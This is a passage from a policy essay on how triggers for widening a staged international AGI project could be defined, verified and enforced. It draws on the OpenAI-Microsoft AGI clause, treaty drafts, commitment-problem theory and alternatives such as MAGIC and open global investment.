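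- Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after AGI, but they would be exclusive only until AGI.
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses in development, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI, with no final date.

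The research clause combines an event with a date, as Intelsat's deadline for renegotiation did. The date limits the stakes of a dispute over whether AGI has been reached. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose access to new methods about two years early. By late 2030, verification would make almost no difference to its access.

The revenue share lacked that protection. OpenAI would owe $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue, and only the panel could end the obligation. OpenAI would therefore have wanted the panel to confirm AGI as early as possible, while Microsoft would have gained from every year without that confirmation.

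The new agreement also let Microsoft try to build its own AGI, alone or with others, which it had reportedly been barred from doing until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but an engineer could check compliance without deciding what counted as AGI.

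OpenAI's announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, how many there would be, what they could examine or how long they could take. The same details are missing for the panels that MacAskill's treaty and his convention propose for states. OpenAI had to declare AGI before the panel could act. The panel could then confirm or reject the declaration, but nothing in the published terms let it begin an inquiry itself or let Microsoft ask for one.

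Both chief executives had meanwhile disparaged the concept of AGI, on which the agreement depended. In August 2025 Altman had called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would define what that meant when the time came. A company can run its research without a prior definition, but a panel of outside experts would have needed one.

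### The clause disappears

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Microsoft published the statement as OpenAI was bringing in Amazon as an investor. Two months later, the process was apparently no longer in place.

Under the amendment of 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now also have one. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

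They are very probably right about the payments and the licence, which now depend on dates. However, the announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or what happened to Microsoft's research rights. Those rights could in principle still end early if a panel verified AGI, though keeping a panel for that alone would be odd.

| Version | Condition | Evidence | Declaring body | Consequence | Fallback date |
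|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious competitor is close to AGI | Not stated | OpenAI, by implication | OpenAI stops competing and assists | None |
| Microsoft contract, 2019 | A system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not reported | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licences do not cover the system | 2030, according to later reports |
| Addition of 2023 | AI could earn investors their maximum profits | A method that Microsoft approves | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's exclusive rights end | 2030, according to later reports |
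| Revision of October 2025 | AGI under the contract | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue share end | 2030 for research rights; none stated for the rest |
| Amendment of April 2026 | None announced | None needed | None needed | Payments and licence end | 2030 for payments; 2032 for the licence |

There is no public sign that anyone ever appointed the panel, and neither the October nor the April announcement names a member. The panel cannot have verified AGI before the April amendment, because verification would have ended the revenue share, which OpenAI was still paying. The best-known attempt to have outsiders certify AGI therefore lasted six months and provides no evidence about how such a panel would work.

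Its short life does suggest why companies prefer dates. OpenAI presented the amendment as a source of certainty and predictability. Both companies can plan around a fixed payment period, whereas a trigger that might take effect next year or never is hard to budget for or explain to investors. Dates suited them because they were dividing money and licences rather than certifying that a model was safe.

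Amazon's investment in OpenAI may contain a newer AGI trigger. While the terms were still under negotiation, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. According to Mentat, a weaker source, the eventual filing redacts the milestone's definition, and Altman has denied making new deals that stop when OpenAI reaches AGI.

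If Mentat's account is correct, Amazon has to pay only if one of the two conditions is met before the end of 2028. This is the reverse of a fallback date, because the obligation lapses if neither condition is met by then. In a staged plan, an expiry date like this would let a leading state escape its promise by waiting.

### What the analogy leaves out

OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI too early, because a declaration would have freed it from obligations. The leading state in a staged plan has a motive to delay, because it would lose votes once it made the declaration. The 2025 expert panel could guard against a false claim, but it had no power to act if OpenAI made no claim. If a treaty copied that arrangement, the leading state could keep other countries from being admitted by never submitting a declaration to the experts.

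The other large difference is the role of courts. Both companies bargained knowing that if OpenAI's board declared AGI on flimsy grounds, Microsoft could sue for damages or for an order to preserve its access. A judge might not have ruled on whether the system was AGI, but could have examined whether the board had followed the contract and acted in good faith.

The protection has limits even between private parties. Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, and in May 2026 a federal jury found for OpenAI after its lawyers argued that he had filed too late (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)). He said he would appeal. A competitor trying to enforce OpenAI's charter would probably have a weaker claim than Microsoft would have had, since a published statement of principles is not a contract with that competitor. The lawsuit did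 make public the 2019 contract and Microsoft's planning documents, which neither company had released.

No court can compel a state in the same way. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it relies on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 it found that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for acts that included laying mines in Nicaragua's harbours. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and never paid.

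## How the conditions compare, who declares them met, and whether the promise would hold

No court can compel a leading state to admit its partners, so whether the promise would hold depends largely on how the drafters word the trigger and what the partners can do if the state ignores it. The comparison below covers the main cases, including some in which meeting the condition would release information, open talks or end a halt rather than admit anyone. It leaves out "Plan A" in *AI 2040* because that plan leaves no national project to join.

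| Case | Condition | Evidence | Declaring body | Consequence | Fallback date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An adequate control system is in effective operation | Not stated | Not stated | US stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares know-how | None |
| McMahon Act, 1946 | Effective international safeguards exist | Not stated | US Congress | Exchange on industrial uses may resume | None |
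| Intelsat, 1964 | The initial global system is operating | Not stated | Nobody named | Report, then a conference on new terms | 1 January 1969, for the report |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious competitor is close to AGI | Not stated | OpenAI, by implication | OpenAI stops competing and assists | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | American victory is clear | Not stated | US government | Adversaries receive benefits and a promise of non-interference | None |
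| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Both governments accept a treaty | Advice from the AIs that negotiated it | US and Chinese governments | Both replace their chips at the same pace | None |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | AGI under the contract | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue share end | 2030, for research rights only |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Alignment methods work and controls on misuse exist | A research record built up over years | US and China, by consensus | The halt ends | None |
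| Draft AGI treaty, 2026 | Five years have passed since AGI | Not stated | Expert committee, "if necessary" | Definitive arrangements fall due | 2045 |
| MacAskill's convention, 2026 | An intelligence explosion is beginning | Benchmarks, investment and economic data, as guidelines | Expert panel | One-month US pause and a convention | None |
| Amodei's coalition, June 2026 | The applicant meets the coalition's standards | Not stated | The coalition, by no stated rule | Chips, benefits and mutual defence | None |

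The evidence column has the most gaps. In eight of the eleven cases, outsiders cannot tell what evidence the declaring body should consider. Only three cases have a fallback date, and Microsoft's covered only one of its rights. Intelsat had a fallback date, and the United States kept that promise.

### Checking, delay and leverage

Partners need a trigger that they can check, that the leader can't delay, and that takes effect while they can still bargain. None of the four kinds of condition meets all three requirements by itself.

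Outsiders can check a capability condition fairly well while companies sell their best models, because any customer can test them, but a national project could keep its best model to itself. *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on what it would take for other democracies to build frontier AI without the United States, predicts that the leading systems will become less visible to everyone else if the US government restricts them. The country leading the project could also delay a passing result by not running the test or by running it on a weakened model. A lower threshold, such as "AI leads half of the project's research", could give partners some time to bargain while they still have leverage, whereas a threshold of AGI itself might leave them none.

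A limit on training compute is harder to evade, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. The draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) addresses this by letting the head of its technical body change an important threshold immediately. The change could last up to thirty days without approval from the United States and China. A staged plan could use a similar rule to keep a capability threshold from becoming obsolete between meetings.

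Safety conditions are the worst triggers. Outsiders can't verify that they have been met without deep access to the model, and the leader can always ask for one more test. They also tend to be met late, because a team can show that a system is safe only after building it, and by then the leader already has it.

A date is easy to check, and the leader can delay it only by amending the text, but AGI may arrive first. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2028 to 2037, widening on 1 January 2030 has an 80% chance of coming before AGI, while widening on 1 January 2035 has only a 30% chance. The leader will bargain for a late date because an early one leaves it fewer years of sole control.

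Both the leader and its rival can delay a public geopolitical event such as a treaty signature. The leader can do so by offering terms the rival is bound to refuse. If allies may buy votes "once China has signed", Beijing can influence when Britain or Japan becomes a co-owner. But the rival would at least be signing while it still has something to trade. Another geopolitical condition, Aschenbrenner's clear American victory, can be met only once the other countries have lost most of their leverage.

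The best trigger is probably a capability threshold set well below AGI or an early date, whichever comes first. The threshold should be met first if progress is fast, and the date would still arrive if the leader hid its results. Neither condition shows that the system is safe, so the new owners would need a separate rule on what the project may build next.

### Who appoints the declaring body

| Declaring body | Who appoints it | Who controls its evidence | Does its verdict bind the leader? |
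|---|---|---|---|
| Leading government | Its own political system | The same government | Only until it changes its mind |
| Board inside the project | The legislature, president or company that set it up | The project | Yes, until that authority changes the rules |
| Expert panel | Unstated in MacAskill's plans and in OpenAI's 2025 terms | The project, unless the treaty grants access | Only if the treaty gives its finding automatic effect |
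| Vote of members | Each government sends its own delegate | Mostly the leader | On paper, though the leader may hold enough votes to block it |
| The calendar | Nobody | No evidence needed | Yes, unless the parties amend the date |

If members vote on whether the trigger has been met, they may declare it met too early, because most of them stand to gain. A leader with enough votes could stop them.

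MIRI's draft is more specific than most about these questions. Its American-Chinese Executive Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General, and either country could reject a candidate. Staff would have supervised access to the code and data for each monitored training run, which could start only if American and Chinese inspectors both approved. The technical body could pause a run that alarmed it, but Council members could veto its decisions. The technical body could also test new models, but the details would be secret by default and only summaries could be shared, so a country outside the Council would often have to trust a summary.

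Those rules make it easy to stop and hard to proceed. That suits a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, because stopping by mistake is usually safer than proceeding by mistake. In a staged plan, the same rules would help the leader, which already has the most power, because a delay leaves it in control.

#### A panel of nine

Suppose a treaty creates a nine-member panel that decides by simple majority, so five votes are enough to declare the trigger met. If the leading state appoints five of the members and they follow its wishes, it controls whether the panel declares the trigger met, whatever the other four think.

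The partners object, and the leader offers a compromise. It will name only four of the panel's nine members, and a declaration will need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The leader's appointees can no longer make a declaration alone, but they can still block one, because the other five members are a vote short. A leader that wants to postpone widening can therefore still do so.

If a panel has *n* members and a declaration needs *q* votes, the leader's appointees can block it when there are more than *n* − *q* of them. With nine members and a two-thirds rule, a declaration needs six votes, so four appointees can block it.

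| Members the leader names | Votes needed | Can they declare alone? | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | No | No |
| 3 | 6 | No | No |

Experts don't always vote as the government that chose them would like. Suppose the condition has been met, all the other members vote to say so, and each of the leader's appointees has an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing. Under the original rule, the four others need at least one of the leader's five appointees to join them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Under the compromise, the five others need at least one of four, and the chance is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. The compromise makes an honest declaration slightly less likely because the partners still need one vote from the leader's appointees, but there are fewer appointees who might agree.

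Giving the partners a majority creates the opposite problem, since their five appointees could declare the trigger met before it was. Instead, the leader could name three members, the partners could name three, and the two sides could choose the last three together. With five votes needed, each side would have to persuade two of the three joint members. The treaty would need to say who would appoint the joint members if the two sides could not agree. This could be the president of an international court, who already makes such appointments in some arbitrations.

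A leader could also block a declaration by leaving its seats empty. If a declaration needs six votes on a nine-seat panel and the leader never fills its four seats, only five members can vote. Requiring votes from two thirds of the serving members would prevent this, because four of those five could then decide.

### Why a promise may not survive a shift in power

Even a perfect panel can only announce that the condition has been met. The leader then has to give up votes, and it may no longer have a good reason to.

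The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in 1995. Two states can fail to agree even when a peaceful bargain would leave both better off. If one is about to become much stronger, it can promise to keep sharing, but the other knows it will want better terms after the shift. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that several apparently different causes of war are forms of this same commitment problem, which arises when power shifts greatly and quickly. AGI could shift power further and faster than anything Fearon or Powell had in mind.

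Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading state would lose 48 units a year in control and profit by widening the project. Before AGI, its partners can make it lose 60 units a year if it refuses, by withholding chip-making machines, closing their markets or calling their researchers home, so it is 12 units a year better off keeping its promise. After AGI it needs them less, and they can make it lose only 20. It is then 28 units a year better off breaking the promise, even though the treaty is the same and it may have been sincere when it signed.

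The timing of the trigger therefore matters as much as its wording. If the partners' leverage fell evenly from 60 to 20 over four years, it would drop below 48 after about fourteen months. A leader that looked only at these costs would honour a trigger that came before then and ignore one that came later.

Whether the promise would hold also depends on its size. Suppose the 48 units are what the leader loses by giving up 24 percentage points of the vote, at two units a point. After AGI, the partners' 20 units of leverage would equal the leader's loss from giving up ten points. A leader might then keep part of its promise, so partners might do better to ask for a smaller share that they can defend.

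Another approach is to keep the partners' leverage from falling. The kill switches and divided weights in MacAskill's note are meant to do this, but in the example they would have to add more than 28 units a year. Intelsat's partners kept their leverage without any special mechanism, while Britain lost most of its leverage over the United States once the bomb worked.

Partners who foresee this have a reason to use their leverage while they have it. They might demand votes immediately, refuse to supply the project or, in the extreme case, sabotage it. Fearon and Powell's argument is similar: expecting a promise to be broken can lead a country to start a war before that happens.

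The example treats the leading state as a single decision-maker, but governments change. Five American presidential elections fall between now and 2045, the fallback date in MacAskill's draft treaty. A president who had to keep the promise would face the downsides of admitting other countries, while most of the benefits of making the promise would have gone to a predecessor.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

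In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew a similar promise. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

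The pledge had a condition and a consequence, but Anthropic decided whether the condition was met and could change the text without anyone else's consent. OpenAI and Microsoft also revised their AGI terms, but each revision needed both companies' agreement. A promise that one party can rewrite alone gives the other parties little protection, even if its trigger is precise.

The comparison with a staged plan is loose. Anthropic had promised to accept delays, whereas a leading state would be promising to share votes, and Anthropic changed a voluntary policy rather than breaking a contract. It also had a serious argument, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But when the time came to admit others, a leading state could similarly argue that new members would slow the project down while a rival caught up. That argument would be most persuasive in a close race.

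### Ownership from the first day

The strongest alternative to staging is to give partners their full shares and votes before AGI exists. The leader would then have to take these away to regain sole control, whereas under a staged plan it could keep sole control by doing nothing. Taking property is more conspicuous than delay, and it may also harm people inside the leading country. Three proposals would share a project or its ownership widely from the start, but each has a major drawback.

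#### Open global investment

Bostrom describes open global investment as "basically the status quo", or as a model that the status quo imperfectly approximates. He does not claim great confidence in it and developed it so that people could compare it with other options. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to investors worldwide, and the host government would regulate the companies and give investors extra assurances against seizure. In his main example, one American company lists its shares, and foreign governments, including rivals, may buy up to perhaps 20 per cent per country.

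Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If the 4.2 per cent of the world's people who live in the United States held equal parts of a project and everyone else held nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is modest, but the figure for the national project rests on the generous assumption that all Americans would have an equal say in it.

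Votes might be spread less widely than shares. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the company sold 99 million one-vote shares to the public and gave its founders one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would own 1 per cent of the company but hold 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee this.

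This approach does help with the commitment problem. American shareholders could still resist a seizure politically however weak other countries became, so some of the deterrent against breaking the promise would remain after AGI.

The main drawback for foreign partners is that the United States would keep control as host. It could ban a product, stop the company from selling its best models abroad, or limit foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds. A Korean pension fund could own part of the world's leading AI company even if Korean firms could not buy its best model. Countries would also have to pay the market price for their shares, so the poorest would have almost no say. The drawback for the United States would be foreign, possibly including Chinese, ownership of a strategic asset. This arrangement would also leave rival projects free to race unless governments added a separate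 agreement.

#### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more radical plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which one highly secure institution would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. All other training above a compute limit, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. The United States and China might champion the project with an initial group of supporters, but it would need to make "early credible commitments" that all other nations could take part. Members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both powers.

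Even here, membership would not give a country full access. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may conflict with security. They would let many countries join the moratorium but allow few people to work on the most advanced research, and they would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. A member could receive the project's medical discoveries without learning how they were made.

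MAGIC would still have triggers. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends the consortium, would allow innovation "once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it would be safe and beneficial. In the more detailed sequence that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, the institution would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, make them provably safe, and expand their abilities slowly. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC would remove the decision about when to let a country in, but someone would still have to declare a safety condition met, and safety conditions are the hardest kind to verify.

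The drawback is a worldwide halt to work that companies now do routinely. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, over ten times the proposed limit. The United States would give up its lead on the first day. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect a "safety tax", in that safer designs may be slower to develop or less useful, and they acknowledge that a single institution might try fewer ideas than many competing institutions would. They explicitly leave political feasibility out of their paper.

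#### A project without the United States

Other countries could also build their own system instead of waiting for an invitation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little money or computing power to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can split the cost of a single model.

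Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They extrapolate from past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and warn that this method has significant limitations. They also note that the figures cover one run and one cluster, whereas a frontier laboratory may pay for several such projects a year.

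*The Moonshot* prices the whole enterprise and arrives at roughly $500 billion over four years:

- $275–300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them;
- $80 billion to keep voters and host regions on side, for example through subsidies for electricity;
- about $65 billion for staff, including compensation for the shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies;
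- $25 billion to buy existing AI companies;
- $25 billion for rented and requisitioned computing power until the data centres open;
- about $16 billion for energy, grid improvements and the use of foreign AI agents.

The essay presents these figures as guesses, accurate at best to the right order of magnitude, but they suggest how far current efforts fall short. EFAI's seven governments are considering 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would keep about 11,400 chips running around the clock, or 0.4 per cent of 3 million. EFAI's industrial partners may add more.

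The partnership would also depend on the United States, despite aiming not to. Abecassis and colleagues assume continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. *The Moonshot* proposes that members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if the US government stops the sales. That would use up much of the leverage they could otherwise bring to bargaining for a place in an American project.

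Members would also have a commitment problem, because the United States might offer one of them, such as Britain, large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. *The Moonshot* suggests that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance in a form they cannot take back, so any member that left would lose its stake. A leading state could borrow this idea by transferring the later members' shares to an independent trustee on the day the project began. The trustee would release them when the trigger was met, without any action by the leader.

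The plan in *The Moonshot* also has stages, but countries could join later by paying more than the founders, without a condition having to be met first. The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Others could contribute money for guaranteed access but would not get full votes.

A middle-power project could be useful to its members even if it never caught up. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it could strengthen their negotiating position without dominating the frontier. In the earlier example, it might raise the loss that partners could impose on the leader after AGI from 20 to 50, just above the 48 that the leader would lose by widening. The leader would then have a reason to keep its promise. But the governments would have to commit enormous sums years beforehand to a technical project that might fail. *The Moonshot* acknowledges that "in the real world, none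 of this will happen."

### The case for staging

Supporters of staging can reply that a fairer plan doesn't help if nobody adopts it. MAGIC needs a treaty that stops the world's leading companies, and the middle-power partnership needs several parliaments to approve the most expensive technology project they have ever funded. Companies would keep improving their models during the negotiations. A few governments that already trust one another could agree much sooner.

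The need for secrecy is another reason to start with few countries. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could protect its research from spies, and Hausenloy and colleagues restrict access for much the same reason. Stolen weights could let a rival build a more dangerous system, and the members could not undo the theft by a later vote.

American consent is the most important consideration. Forethought lists what an international project should achieve in rough order of importance and puts political feasibility first, ahead of preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence. A plan the United States rejects does nothing to restrain it, so this order makes sense even though it can look cynical. Forethought also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, which is a reason to settle the lasting division of votes later.

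A promise can therefore be worth accepting even if the leader will probably break it. Suppose the United States has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to give its allies 40 percentage points of the vote from the start. The expected value to them is 4 points. Now suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to a staged plan that gives them 10 points at once and promises 30 more later, and a 25 per cent chance of then keeping that promise. The staged plan has an expected value of 0.5 × (10 + 0.25 × 30), or 8.75 points, more than twice as much.

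Most of that advantage comes from the first ten points. If the staged plan gave the allies nothing at the start and promised all 40 points later, it would be worth 5, hardly more than the plan the United States would probably refuse. If the United States kept such promises only one time in ten, this version of the staged plan would be worth 2.

The calculation leaves out what allies give up when they join. If they gave up independent frontier training, as MacAskill's draft treaty would require, and never received the promised votes, they could end up weaker than if they had refused to join. The draft reduces this risk by giving the other founders equity and placing data centres on their territory before bargaining over the definitive arrangements begins.
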